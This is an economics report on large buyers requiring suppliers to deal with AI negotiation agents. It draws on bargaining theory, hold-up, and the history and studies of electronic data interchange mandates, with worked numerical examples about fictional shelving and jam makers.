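# Large Buyers, Their Suppliers and Compulsory AI Agents

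## How bargaining power works between a large buyer and its suppliers

Large companies buy from thousands of smaller ones, and they often dictate how suppliers trade with them as well as the price. Long before today's AI systems, some made suppliers exchange orders and invoices by computer in an agreed format, a practice known as electronic data interchange (EDI). A mandate is a buyer's demand that suppliers adopt a system or face a penalty or the loss of business. Some large buyers now use AI software instead of purchasing staff to deal with suppliers.

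A hypothetical firm of forty people makes steel shelving and sells 60 percent of it to one supermarket chain. The chain writes to say that, from the next contract on, the firm must agree prices, payment terms and delivery dates with the chain's AI agent. The purchasing manager whom the firm's owner has phoned for eleven years will no longer discuss them. The firm must also reformat its product data, connect its order system and train two people, all at its own expense.

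The firm is fictional, and its order is blunter than any known at Walmart, but Walmart does use AI to negotiate with some suppliers. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the retailer uses a chatbot from the California company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with suppliers of equipment for its own use. Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe AI negotiation moving from low-value, repetitive deals like these toward key purchasing decisions.

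### Dependence and power

How much the letter hurts depends mostly on how badly each side needs the other. Supplier dependence is how much a supplier would lose if a given buyer stopped trading with it. The shelving firm would lose most of its income. A dominant buyer is one that takes so large a share of its suppliers' sales that most of them cannot afford to lose it, whether or not a competition court would call it dominant. Each side's outside option is what it gets if the deal fails. The firm could sell some shelving to other shops, and the chain could buy from the next-best maker.

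The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic account of relations like this one. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without adding over whom, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. Power belongs to the relation. A depends on B more strongly the more A wants what B can provide, and less strongly the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The power of A over B is the resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

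P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The definition concerns what A could do, so a chain has this power even if it has never threatened a supplier. Dependence also runs both ways. If the chain could find no other shelving, each side would have power over the other, and Emerson insisted that this balance would not cancel out their power.

Weaker parties can respond to a painful demand in two ways. They can make the demand easier to meet, as the firm would by finding better software for connecting to the chain, but this leaves the imbalance unchanged and the firm open to the next demand. Or they can change the dependence itself, and Emerson identified four ways to do this. The firm could learn to want the chain's business less, find other customers, make shelving that the chain wants more, or join with other makers so that the chain has no other supplier to turn to. Competition law may restrict the last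 option. A system that makes suppliers interchangeable worsens the imbalance, because it makes the chain less dependent on the firm.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to companies in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argue that a company's dependence on an outsider rests on how important the outsider's resource is, how few alternative sources exist, and how much discretion the outsider has over who gets it. They added discretion to Emerson's scheme. A chain that has signed a five-year contract has less discretion than one that can reassign its shelving orders every quarter.

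Economists define bargaining power narrowly, as the ability to obtain a larger share of the gains from a trade. Buyer power is a buyer's ability to push prices or terms below what competition among buyers would give, and economists call it monopsony when there is only one buyer. In *The Economics of Buyer Power*, the economist Roman Inderst separates two ways of using it. In the monopsony case, the buyer purchases less and so drives down the market price, which also helps rival buyers. In the bargaining case, which is the one the shelving firm faces, the buyer extracts better terms from one supplier at a time.

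### What an AI agent changes

In this report, an AI agent means software built on an AI model that pursues a goal, such as agreeing a contract, over several steps with limited human input. Definitions elsewhere vary. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 products and looked for four properties: working mostly without human input, breaking a high-level goal into steps, acting directly on other systems, and handling a range of tasks. A program that only negotiates purchasing contracts could have the first three properties and still be excluded, because the index leaves out tools for a single domain.

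An agent differs from older software because it works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A form only collects the firm's figures. A web portal shows orders and stores documents, and a person at the chain reads them and decides. A scripted chatbot replies, but only along branches that a programmer wrote beforehand. If the owner offers faster delivery in return for earlier payment and no branch covers that trade, the conversation stalls or passes to a person. An agent can weigh the offer against its goal and produce a counteroffer that nobody wrote in advance. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) likewise includes the lack of a pre-defined script in its definition.

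The two kinds of bargaining software are hard to separate in practice, because buyers also set rules for their agents and the term "negotiation agent" covers both. The difference that matters to the supplier is that a negotiation agent replaces the human buyer it could argue with, while a form or portal does not.

### The bargaining formula

Suppose that the year's shelving contract is worth 100 to the two sides together, in thousands of dollars. This is the surplus: the value of the shelving to the chain minus the cost of making it. The price only decides who gets how much. If the talks fail, the firm can make 10 elsewhere and the chain can gain 40 by buying elsewhere. Neither will accept less than that, so the two really bargain over what remains, which Inderst calls the net surplus. The supplier gets its outside option plus a share of the remainder:

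supplier's gain = supplier's option + share × (surplus − supplier's option − buyer's option)

With an equal split, which economists call the symmetric Nash bargaining solution, the firm gets 10 + ½ × (100 − 10 − 40) = 35 and the chain gets the other 65.

After the letter arrives, the firm spends 12 to set up the system before any talks begin. The system holds every maker's catalog in the same format, so the chain can switch suppliers more easily, which raises its outside option from 40 to 60. The remainder shrinks to 30, and the firm gets 10 + 15 = 25, or 13 after the set-up cost.

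The firm accepts, because accepting leaves it with 13 and refusing would leave it with 10. Someone who saw only the signature would count it as a willing adopter, although the mandate has cost it 22 of its original 35. The firm would have accepted any set-up cost below 15. It pays the set-up cost of 12 once, but it receives the lower price every year. Over four years of unchanged trade, the firm loses 12 to the system and another 40, which no invoice shows, to the lower price.

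One part of the formula is open to serious doubt: it gives each side credit for its outside option even if that side would never use it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the formula with a model of strategic bargainers exchanging offers, in which an option has no effect unless its owner would actually leave. The laboratory results fitted the strategic model better than the formula. On this account, the chain's option of 40 was an empty threat as long as an equal split gave it 50, so the firm would have started at 50. Once the chain's option reaches 60, the threat is real, and the firm gets 40, or 28 after the set-up cost.

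The mandate lowers the price by 10 under both models, but this is a coincidence of the numbers used. A rise in the chain's option from 20 to 40 would cost the firm 10 under the formula and nothing under the strategic analysis. Advice to suppliers also depends on the model. Before the mandate, a new customer who raised the firm's own option from 10 to 30 would gain it another 10 under the formula, but nothing under the strategic analysis, because the firm still would not leave. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

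### Five channels

The letter affected the firm in several ways at once, and a real mandate may have only some of those effects. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the rest of the original bargain the same.

| Channel | What changes | Supplier ends with (35 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Supplier pays 12 to set up | 23 |
| Lock-in | Supplier's outside option falls from 10 to 4 | 32 |
| Information | Supplier gets a third of the remainder, not half | about 27 |
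| Replaceability | Buyer's outside option rises from 40 to 60 | 25 |
| Commitment | Buyer makes a final offer that the supplier believes | just over 10 |

Suppliers' complaints are about cost, which weighs most on small suppliers because connecting a system costs about the same for a contract worth 100 as for one worth 1,000. In PYMNTS's *How AI Killed Information Asymmetry in B2B Procurement*, an executive at the payments company Boost said that the difficulty tends to be in connecting suppliers and gathering the data. A supplier that adopts a system under pressure, sees little benefit from it and lacks the means to use it well (a "coerced adopter") may keep paying long after set-up.

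A supplier is locked in when leaving a buyer or its system would cost more than staying on worse terms. Lock-in can develop gradually. The shelving maker trains its staff on the chain's system, plans production around the chain's delivery dates and lets its one traveling salesperson go. Two years later, its outside option is 4.

The information channel works differently, because the formula assumes that both sides know all the figures. In practice, the firm's best protection is often that the chain doesn't know the lowest price the firm would accept. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes an opening stage in which each party tries to discover the other's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, while misrepresenting its own. Data extraction is a buyer's gathering of information about a supplier's costs, limits or customers through a system the supplier must use.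 It shortens the opening stage for the buyer only. The buyer's agent can ask for a cost breakdown, and every counteroffer it receives is a further clue to the supplier's reservation price. Fortune (2021) reported that Pactum's software tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation. The shelving firm has less chance to learn, because it negotiates this contract only once a year.

Being easy to replace does the supplier the most lasting damage in the worked example. The software company SAP advertises that agents can find new suppliers quickly and speed up replacing those that have become too expensive or unreliable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* warns managers that automated negotiation may displace their favorite incumbents. Both claims are expectations rather than measurements, and SAP has a commercial interest in its own. The underlying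 theory is better supported. The economics consultancy Oxera summarizes models in which a buyer with more alternatives pays lower prices across the board, and a supplier with better alternatives charges higher ones.

So the effect should vary a great deal between suppliers. In *Agentic Procurement* (2026), Activant Capital, which invests in this kind of software, expects prices to fall toward cost for interchangeable suppliers selling to a specification, while makers of patented components demand tougher terms. Inderst, who has no such commercial interest, similarly argues that even a small supplier has substantial bargaining power if its product has loyal customers, but steel shelving has few. Buyers' software more readily considers vendors that supply clear prices and standardized specifications, PYMNTS notes, but supplying this data also makes the firm easy to compare with rivals.

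A buyer can gain bargaining power by limiting its own freedom to pay more. Schelling imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. Simply stating the lower price achieves little. But if the buyer makes a binding, certified bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale. An agent whose board has authorized a payment of no more than $16,000 has the same advantage, provided that the board cannot easily meet again and the seller knows it.

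An AI agent can help a large buyer commit to its terms in advance. Pactum tells customers that their staff set price thresholds and term ranges before any conversation begins, and that the system stays within them. The owner of a shelving firm can spend an hour explaining the price of steel, but the software has no authority to go beyond those limits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining in supply chains, suggests that ordinary engineering choices, such as a cap on the number of rounds or an automatic profit check, may work as commitments of this kind, though it leaves the idea for later tests. Size also helps. Schelling observed that the advantage goes to the party that can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it. A chain with a thousand suppliers has that advantage over the shelving firm.

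The tactic works only if the supplier believes that the offer is final. Pactum advertises that its system passes a negotiation to a human buyer when the negotiation calls for judgment, so a supplier that knows this has a reason to be difficult in order to reach a human. The tactic can also end in stalemate. If the chain sets its threshold below what the supplier can accept, or the supplier has bound itself to a price of its own, both lose a deal that they wanted.

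### Hold-up

The supplier's spending on the buyer's system is a relationship-specific investment, meaning it is worth much less outside that relationship. This exposes the supplier to hold-up, in which the buyer reopens the terms after the supplier has invested and takes part of the return.

If the system instead costs 20 to set up and the chain promises to keep the old price, the firm expects 35 − 20 = 15. This is more than the 10 it would get by refusing, so it invests. The chain then uses its new alternatives to renegotiate the price, leaving the firm with 25, or 5 after the set-up cost. The firm would have done better to refuse, but it stays because it can't recover the 20 and 25 a year is still better than 10. A firm that foresaw this would not have invested, so hold-up can also prevent projects that would have benefited both sides.

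Even the original example contains a mild version of this. If the two sides had bargained over the price and the set-up cost of 12 together, the surplus would have been 88 and the firm would have ended with 10 + ½ × (88 − 70) = 19. It ended with 13 because it paid the set-up cost before bargaining.

*Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) recounts the textbook case, in which the body maker Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity for General Motors in 1919. Because General Motors could then have threatened to buy elsewhere, the two first signed a contract requiring it to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a margin. The contract protected Fisher so well that Fisher could hold up General Motors instead. When General Motors asked in 1922 for new body plants beside its assembly plants, Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay half of the additional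 investment, while still paying a price meant to reward Fisher for financing its plants itself. General Motors ended the arrangement by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926.

Historians and economists still dispute the facts of this case, and the economist Ronald Coase doubted that hold-up matters much, since a firm that cheats its partners loses future business. Klein replies that reputation and contracts usually prevent hold-up, but that no contract foresees everything. Hold-up is hard to identify from outside because it doesn't require deceit, only an unforeseen change and a partner placed to profit from it. When PYMNTS's *Amazon Seeks Supplier Discounts Amid Ongoing Tariff Fight* reported Amazon's requests in early 2026, Amazon described its approach as part of its standard process. A supplier that had just spent heavily on selling through Amazon might have seen it otherwise. For the shelving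 firm, the lesson of Fisher Body is to get a volume or price commitment before connecting anything, but a supplier with an outside option of 10 will struggle to get one.

### How a supplier can gain

So far the surplus has stayed at 100, so one side could gain only at the other's expense. Many trading systems increase the surplus by cutting errors, speeding up payment and saving both sides clerical work. Suppose the chain's system raises it to 150, with everything else as in the mandate. The firm then gets 10 + ½ × (150 − 70) = 50, or 38 after the set-up cost, compared with 35 before the letter. The chain gains far more, going from 65 to 100. The firm is still better off under the mandate, even if its owner fought it, at least until rivals with the same system start competing the savings away.

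The improvement must be large, though. The surplus has to reach 144 for the firm to break even in a single year, or 126 a year if the 12 is spread over four years.

A strong buyer may also make a supplier more inventive. Inderst and Wey (2005), in *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation*, argue that the price a large buyer pays depends entirely on its alternative source of supply, and that this gives the supplier more reason to cut its costs. In the strategic version of the example, the chain's option of 60 decides its share, so it gets 60 whatever the firm does. If the firm cuts its costs by 10, it keeps all 10, instead of the 5 it would keep under an equal split. Inderst adds that large buyers sometimes find it in their own interest to help pay for a supplier's investment, which would partly solve the hold-up problem. These results are theoretical, and they do little for a firm without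 the money to invest.

Some suppliers may prefer dealing with the software. Many of the vendors that Pactum's system deals with had been too small to get much of a human buyer's time, and Pactum told Fortune that some of them felt more "heard" by the bot than they ever had by the customer. Pactum is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible for vendors whose emails used to go unanswered.

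The system's design also matters. If other chains accept the same data format, the shelving firm's investment of 12 is no longer specific to one customer, and the firm's outside option may rise. If it rises from 10 to 20 in the mandate example, the firm gets 30 instead of 25.

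## Electronic data interchange: how suppliers were made to join

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is an early kind of interorganizational system, a computer system that two or more firms use to trade or share data. Its main promise was a data format that many buyers accept. American carmakers and department stores began demanding EDI from their suppliers in the 1980s, and researchers later interviewed and surveyed enough small firms to show roughly how joining affected them.

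### How an order traveled

Before electronic data interchange (EDI), a buyer's computer printed a purchase order, somebody mailed it, and a clerk at the supplier typed it into the supplier's own system. Invoices and payments were handled the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Messages Are Taming the Paper Tiger*, General Motors was sending 300,000 paper checks a month to nearly 6,000 suppliers in 1988. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a coalition of carmakers and suppliers that promoted common standards, estimated that the industry wasted $2 billion a year on paper bills and order forms, though the group was campaigning for EDI and had reason to prefer a large number.

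O'Callaghan and Turner (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange Concepts and Issues*, follow a single order through EDI. The buyer's purchasing program generates the order as before. Translation software then converts it to a standard format, and the buyer's computer transmits it. The supplier's translation software converts the message into the layout that its order-entry program expects, and that program treats it like any other order. Neither firm has to rewrite its internal programs, but the two must agree beforehand on the form and content of every kind of message, because the receiving program cannot interpret an ambiguous order. People have to sort out the exceptions by hand, which cancels much of the saving.

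*Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)*, a RAND study for the US Defense Department (Payne and Anderson, 1991), uses an order for light bulbs to show how EDI differs from email. If a firm emails the manufacturer to ask for a case of 100-watt bulbs by Wednesday under their existing contract, the message is not EDI, because a person must read it. It becomes EDI when the number of cases, the item and the date are in fields that both computers recognize. In both cases, people have already agreed the contract. EDI carried the documents, and the purchasing manager and the salesperson still did the bargaining.

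A large company was usually the hub of such a network. Khazanchi (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Benefits of Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) Implementation*, gives the example of Wal-Mart, which had more than 5,000 electronic links to its vendors. Wal-Mart and General Electric ran private networks that their trading partners had to use. Most hubs did not charge partners for using the network, but the partners paid for the phone calls. Other suppliers used an independent network company that worked like an electronic post office, and paid it a set-up fee and then monthly charges for their transactions.

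Suppliers got the full benefit of EDI only if they connected the translation software to their own order-entry, stock and billing programs. Many found this too difficult and put EDI on a separate desktop computer instead. When an order arrived, employees printed it and typed it into the main system, as if it had come in the mail. People in the car industry called this "rip and read".

### What the buyers demanded

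A buyer saves little by moving only some of its suppliers to EDI, because it must keep its paper system, and the clerks who run it, for the rest. O'Callaghan and Turner use "intensity" for the share of a given type of transaction that runs through EDI. The buyer can close its paper system only when intensity reaches 100 percent. It therefore has a reason to pursue even suppliers whose orders hardly matter to it, and these suppliers tend to have the least to gain from joining.

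Carmakers were early to require electronic data interchange (EDI) of their suppliers. According to the trade magazine WardsAuto, General Motors issued directives in 1985 requiring small and middle-sized suppliers, like its largest ones, to communicate with it electronically, and said that it would stop using the mail for administrative data. Chrysler had already required its direct suppliers in 1981 to put bar-coded labels on everything they delivered. By 1989 it had also mandated a standard set of EDI messages for its outside suppliers of materials, according to a University of Houston lecture slide, *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion*. Another slide from the lecture, *DIAS*, describes a Chrysler system that required suppliers to send an electronic notice when they shipped material, so that managers knew what was coming, from whom and by what transport.

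Retailers followed carmakers in pressing suppliers to adopt EDI. Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, report that department store chains, like carmakers, had threatened suppliers that did not adopt it with sanctions such as ending the relationship. Sears insisted on EDI in 1990 but offered suppliers training and the full software, worth $3,000. The Defense Department's deputy secretary declared in May 1988 that EDI was to become the department's "way of doing business", and Payne and Anderson thought it could be the only channel for routine purchases by 1996. They expected the cost to be modest for most vendors but a financial burden for a minority, to whom it might seem unreasonable until more private customers used EDI.

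The demands worked less well than their wording suggests. WardsAuto reported in 1998 that suppliers had been ignoring the carmakers' edicts and deadlines for 13 years. Purchase orders between the carmakers and their direct suppliers were fully electronic as early as 1990, but most of the smaller firms further down the chain still did not trade data electronically with anyone. General Motors had little power over these firms because they sold to its suppliers, not to General Motors itself. Even among direct suppliers, many were ripping and reading. Suppliers stuck bar code labels on boxes to satisfy the customer but had no use for the labels themselves, so nobody scanned them.

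The buyer's demand thus got suppliers to send messages in the right format and label their boxes, which the buyer could check on receipt. It did much less to change how suppliers ran their own offices and plants, where most of their savings would have come from.

### Seven small suppliers in British Columbia

In the summer of 1993, Iacovou and colleagues interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which planned to move its purchasing to EDI by 1996. All seven had fewer than 200 employees. The researchers tried to include small firms that already had EDI but ended up with only two.

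They expected three things to decide what a small firm did. The first was how much benefit its managers saw in EDI, and the second was its readiness, meaning its money and its computer skills. The third was outside pressure, from competitors or from trading partners. Different combinations gave them a typology:

- An unprepared adopter joins under pressure and sees the benefits, but cannot afford to use the system well.
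- A ready adopter joins under pressure, sees the benefits and has the means.
- A coerced adopter joins under pressure with neither.
- An unmotivated adopter joins under pressure and has the means, but sees no point in spending them.
- An initiator joins without any pressure, because it sees the benefits and can pay for them.
- A non-adopter faces no pressure and lacks the means, the interest or both.

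The table gives the researchers' ratings of each firm and the type it belonged to, or would probably belong to if it joined the government's system.

| Firm | Dependence on government | Sees benefits | Readiness | Type | Willing to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Video and print producer | Low | Low | High | Unmotivated | No |
| 2. Office furniture seller (has EDI) | Low | High | High | Ready | Yes |
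| 3. Fresh food wholesaler | High | Low | Low | Coerced | Yes |
| 4. Cleaning chemicals maker (has EDI) | Low | High | High | Initiator | Yes |
| 5. Commercial printer | Low | Low | High | Unmotivated | No |
| 6. Waste recycler | High | Low | Low | Coerced | Yes |
| 7. Small engineering firm | High | High | Low | Unprepared | Yes |

Firm 3 sold 18.5 million Canadian dollars' worth of food a year, including 3.7 million (20 percent) to the government. It had 110 employees, no computer staff, two personal computers and a minicomputer for bookkeeping. Its senior manager expected EDI only to speed up transactions and cut paperwork, but agreed to join to protect the firm's government business. The manager planned to receive EDI messages on a personal computer, print them and process them by hand. Iacovou and colleagues point out that an EDI system used this way is no more useful than a fax machine.

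That plan makes sense given the incentives, because a standalone computer was enough to keep the customer. Software for one could cost as little as a few hundred dollars, while integrating EDI with a firm's other programs could cost over $10,000. Firm 7, a one-woman engineering business with some part-time help and no fax machine, could barely have afforded integration, which would have taken about two-thirds of its $15,000 in working capital. The owner saw the advantages of EDI and still wanted to join, mainly because she was trying to win a major new contract from the government, already the largest of her seven clients.

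Firm 2 went much further, and it did not have to pay for it. The partner that brought it into EDI installed and maintained the system, trained the staff and gave the firm credit points for using it. The software turned the salespeople's office layouts directly into orders, which cut errors and the need for order clerks, and the management was looking for more partners to connect to. This is the study's best case for subsidy, but firm 2 was already unusually capable, with a mainframe and five computer staff. The partner was also a supplier that provided 60 percent of what firm 2 bought, so this was a seller paying to keep a customer's orders. A buyer with plenty of suppliers may have less reason to be generous.

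Firm 1's manager had a different objection, which the shelving maker in the last section shared. The firm competed on quality and long relationships, and the manager feared that EDI would have a "levelling effect" that let smaller companies win government work on price. Less than 8 percent of the firm's sales went to the government, so it could refuse without losing much business. The vice president of firm 4 expected EDI to increase the firm's bargaining power and open up government business. Both could be right, because easy comparison between suppliers helps a chemicals maker looking for new customers but hurts a printer that already has a loyal one.

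Among the five firms without EDI, the three that depended on the government were willing to adopt it and the other two were not, even though the willing firms were the least able to use the system. The two firms that already had EDI were happy to join although they sold little to the government, presumably because adding one more partner would cost them little.

Five firms are too few to settle much, however. If three of the five had said yes for reasons unrelated to dependence, the match would still have been perfect one time in ten. The researchers also chose the seven firms for their variety, so the proportions in the table are not evidence about small suppliers in general. And since the government's system did not exist yet, the five managers were describing what they would do. Iacovou and colleagues concluded that outside pressure was the strongest influence, but they had rated pressure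 as high for all five firms, and only dependence on the government explains why the managers' answers differed.

Van Heck and Ribbers (1999) tested the model on a larger scale in *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SME's*, using structured interviews at 137 Dutch firms with fewer than 100 employees. Among the 83 firms without EDI, expected benefits accounted for half of the variation in their intention to adopt, and pressure for less than a tenth. Among the 54 with EDI, pressure accounted for 41 percent of the variation in how far they had adopted and integrated it, expected benefits for 8 percent and readiness for none. Managers who had not yet joined seem to have been thinking about the benefits of EDI, while those who had joined did so largely because a main customer or supplier wanted it.

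The two researchers go on to say that most small businesses are forced to adopt EDI, but their own classification does not support this. By their measure, only eight of the 54 adopters faced high pressure, and none fitted the description of a coerced adopter. Twenty-two looked like initiators, and another 24 had profiles that should have kept them out of EDI. Pressure can explain differences between adopters without being high for most of them. But the coerced adopter category, which often comes up in discussions of mandates, is based on two Canadian firms that had not yet adopted EDI.

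### Whether threats discourage use

Paul Hart and Carol Saunders offered a reason why a supplier might join under pressure and then do as little as possible. They argue in *Power and Trust* (1997) that a network link gives outsiders access to information that a firm used to keep to itself. A supplier that has just joined under threat will feel vulnerable, because the buyer has shown that it uses its power and can now see more. Over time, this vulnerability stops the two firms from extending EDI to the activities where it would improve coordination most. If the buyer instead treats adoption as a chance to build trust, the relationship can support larger changes, such as redesigning how goods are distributed.

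A buyer could see from EDI messages when a supplier shipped, in what quantities and how reliably. Payne and Anderson listed tighter control over vendors' performance among the attractions of EDI for the Pentagon, and warned that an observer could learn sensitive information from the pattern and volume of transactions alone. But an order or a shipping notice doesn't contain the supplier's costs or the lowest price it would accept, so EDI was a weaker tool for extracting suppliers' data than a negotiation agent.

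Hart and Saunders (1998), in *Emerging Electronic Partnerships*, tested the argument on suppliers. They measured the volume of EDI transactions and their diversity, meaning how many kinds of document the firms exchanged. Both were lower where the customer had more power. Trust was associated with greater diversity but not with volume. That makes sense if volume depends mainly on how much the customer orders, while a wary supplier can put off adding a new kind of document.

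These correlations come from a self-described preliminary investigation, and the causation could run the other way. Buyers may put the most pressure on suppliers that are already slow to adopt electronic data interchange. Powerful customers also tend to have small suppliers, which may have fewer kinds of document to exchange.

*Effects of Relational Factors and Channel Climate on EDI Usage* (Son, Narasimhan and Riggins, 2005) offers a cleaner comparison, because all 233 suppliers in its data dealt with the same large American home-improvement retailer. The volume and diversity of a supplier's EDI use rose when the retailer gave it EDI-related support, but not when the retailer exercised its power. Support worked even better with suppliers that wanted a more cooperative relationship. Every firm in the sample already had an EDI link, so the study can't show whether threats got them to join,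 though they may well have. Its finding that force did not increase use after suppliers had joined agrees with Hart and Saunders.

*The influence of power on trading partner trust in electronic commerce* (Ratnasingam, 2000) found a similar contrast within a single automotive manufacturer. Coercion left its smaller suppliers uncertain and sometimes in conflict with the firm, while persuasion led to open communication and longer relationships. One company is limited evidence, and a firm may well persuade the suppliers it already gets on with and threaten the others.

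Together, the studies make a reasonable case that a buyer can compel a supplier to connect but has to pay or persuade it to make real use of the connection. Iacovou and colleagues recommended this approach to buyers and suggested paying the heaviest subsidies early, when few firms have joined. Few buyers seem to have followed this advice. Khazanchi surveyed 86 firms in Kentucky that used EDI, most of them small or medium-sized, and asked them to score the help they got from trading partners on a scale where 1 meant none and 3 meant substantial. Help with implementation averaged 1.76 and training 1.64, the highest scores of any category.

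### Who kept the savings

The best evidence on a buyer's gains comes from Chrysler. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analyzed a decade of performance data from its assembly centers, controlling for the mix and volume of cars, the complexity of the parts, and model and engineering changes. They found that better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total saving to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year for the company. That is about half of the $200 per car that the industry's action group had promised in 1988 for electronic communication in all operations.

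Chrysler could have paid for its suppliers' systems with a small part of one year's savings. *Chrysler in the 1990's*, also from the Houston lecture, reports that the company had 1,600 outside suppliers. Software for each at the price Sears quoted would have cost $4.8 million, or about 2 percent of those savings. Spending $10,000 on each, to cover integration, would have cost $16 million. These estimates mix figures from different companies and leave out training, maintenance and the larger suppliers' much bigger systems. Even so, money does not look like the main obstacle to subsidies. A buyer that can require EDI has little reason to pay for it, especially if the supplier could then use the same software to serve the buyer's rivals.

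Some suppliers gained as well. R-R Spring, a spring maker with 34 employees, sold to a firm that supplied the seat manufacturer Johnson Controls. According to WardsAuto, EDI helped the firm cut its lead time by two weeks, and the owner said it had also brought in new business. Much of the improvement came from a change in how the firm worked. The owner used to approve every transaction personally, and information could sit on the desk for a week.

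The car industry also ran a trial with Ford, Chrysler, General Motors, Johnson Controls and twelve suppliers from four levels of the supply chain. According to Just Auto's *Fully integrated supply chain management*, schedules took 11 to 13 days to reach the bottom of the chain, down from more than a month, and every participant reported major benefits. These results are close to the best case, because the industry's own action group ran the trial with firms that had agreed to take part. But they do show the benefits that the lower levels had been missing while the mandates covered only the carmakers' direct suppliers.

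The other reports of gains are harder to interpret. *Some outcomes for suppliers*, another Houston slide, says Chrysler's suppliers cut their inventory by up to 75 percent, but that was the largest cut, and Chrysler was introducing just-in-time delivery along with EDI. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Electronic Enterprises* (1994), said that many vendors on Wal-Mart's system had benefited from greater efficiency and sales increases of up to 30 percent. Wal-Mart shared data from its cash registers with those vendors, which helps a supplier plan production, and an ordinary EDI link did not provide that data.

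Khazanchi's survey is better evidence about the typical supplier. It covered eight possible benefits, from cash flow to customer service. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 4 a slight improvement, all eight averaged above 3 but none reached 4. Quality of information and relationships with trading partners scored highest, at 3.83. The better relationships are evidence against the idea that EDI causes resentment, although the survey could not include firms that had quit or gone out of business. Larger firms did not benefit more than smaller ones, and the benefits did not depend on how strongly a customer's demand had influenced the decision to adopt. This last finding is evidence against the simple view that pressure ruins the result, but nearly three-quarters of the firms had done no cost-benefit analysis beforehand, so they may have had little to judge the results against.

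The two surveys differ on whether firms gain from integrating EDI with their own systems. Khazanchi's firms reported larger operational gains the further they had integrated it. Van Heck and Ribbers found no such relationship among their Dutch adopters. They suggested that the gains from integration went to the main customer or supplier that had pushed for it, but they did not measure those partners' gains.

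Suppliers that joined sometimes had to change formats later. Around the turn of the century, General Motors moved its more than 6,000 suppliers from the American message standard to the international one, as Transport Topics' *GM's Format Switch May Have Big Impact on EDI* reported. The new standard was public, so suppliers could reuse the work with other customers that used it. But a supplier that had paid to translate its data into the old format had to pay again, on General Motors' timetable. Joining also became cheaper in those years. Hankins described in 1999 how a large carmaker's small suppliers could trade through a web browser, with little or no new hardware. But unless the browser page is connected to the supplier's own system, somebody still has to retype the order.

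None of these studies measured how the prices suppliers received changed. Khazanchi's eight benefits do not include price, and the Chrysler estimate covers only Chrysler's savings. A supplier like R-R Spring might have cut its costs through EDI, lost the saving in the next round of price talks, and still ticked "improved" on the survey.

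## Who gains when every supplier must adopt: two economic models

A supplier gains most from a buyer's network if its rivals stay out of it. Surveys of firms that used electronic data interchange (EDI) could not detect this, because each firm answered only about itself. Two economic models from the 1990s show how one supplier's decision affects the others.

### One buyer and competing suppliers

Wang and Seidmann (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange*, model a buyer that sells to consumers and faces a linear demand curve, meaning that each dollar it takes off its price adds the same number of sales. Several suppliers with different costs compete for its orders. Each supplier's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises as it makes more, so the buyer has a reason to split its orders among several suppliers.

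As a simpler illustration, suppose a supermarket chain buys 20 truckloads of jam a year from two identical makers, A and B. Costs, prices and profits are in thousands of dollars. Each maker's cost of producing one more load rises steadily from 10 at the start to 20 by the tenth load and 30 by the twentieth, and it supplies jam until the next load would cost more than the price. Paperwork costs the chain another 2 per load. The chain buys ten loads from each maker at 20 a load. Those loads cost the maker 15 each on average, so it makes a profit of 50.

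Then A joins the chain's EDI network, and the paperwork on A's loads disappears. A load from A is now worth 2 more to the chain than one from B, so the chain pays A more and orders more from it. B loses sales although it has changed nothing. B can win them back only by joining too, which ends A's premium.

| Who has joined | A sells | B sells | Chain spends, with paperwork | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
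| Neither | 10 loads at 20 | 10 loads at 20 | 440 | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 11 loads at 21 | 9 loads at 19 | 420 | 60.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | 10 loads at 20 | 10 loads at 20 | 400 | 50 | 50 |

The makers' earnings in the table leave out the cost of connecting. Once both makers have paid it, they are worse off than when everybody used paper, and the chain keeps the whole saving of 40.

Economists call an effect like A's on B an externality, because it falls on somebody who had no part in the decision. Wang and Seidmann show that a supplier's adoption can have a positive externality for the buyer and a negative one for the other suppliers. The buyer and the end consumers may then be the only ones who gain. Consumers benefit because a chain with lower costs has a reason to cut the price of jam and sell more of it. The makers would gain a little from those extra sales, but the illustration leaves this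 out by fixing the order at 20 loads.

The same result can hold when the buyer pays suppliers to join. Suppose that connecting costs each maker 12. Neither will connect without a payment, since going first adds only 10.5 to its earnings. If the chain pays each maker 3, joining becomes worthwhile whatever the other does. Both join and end with 41 each, down from 50, while the chain spends 6 to save 40. A subsidy is therefore weak evidence that suppliers gained.

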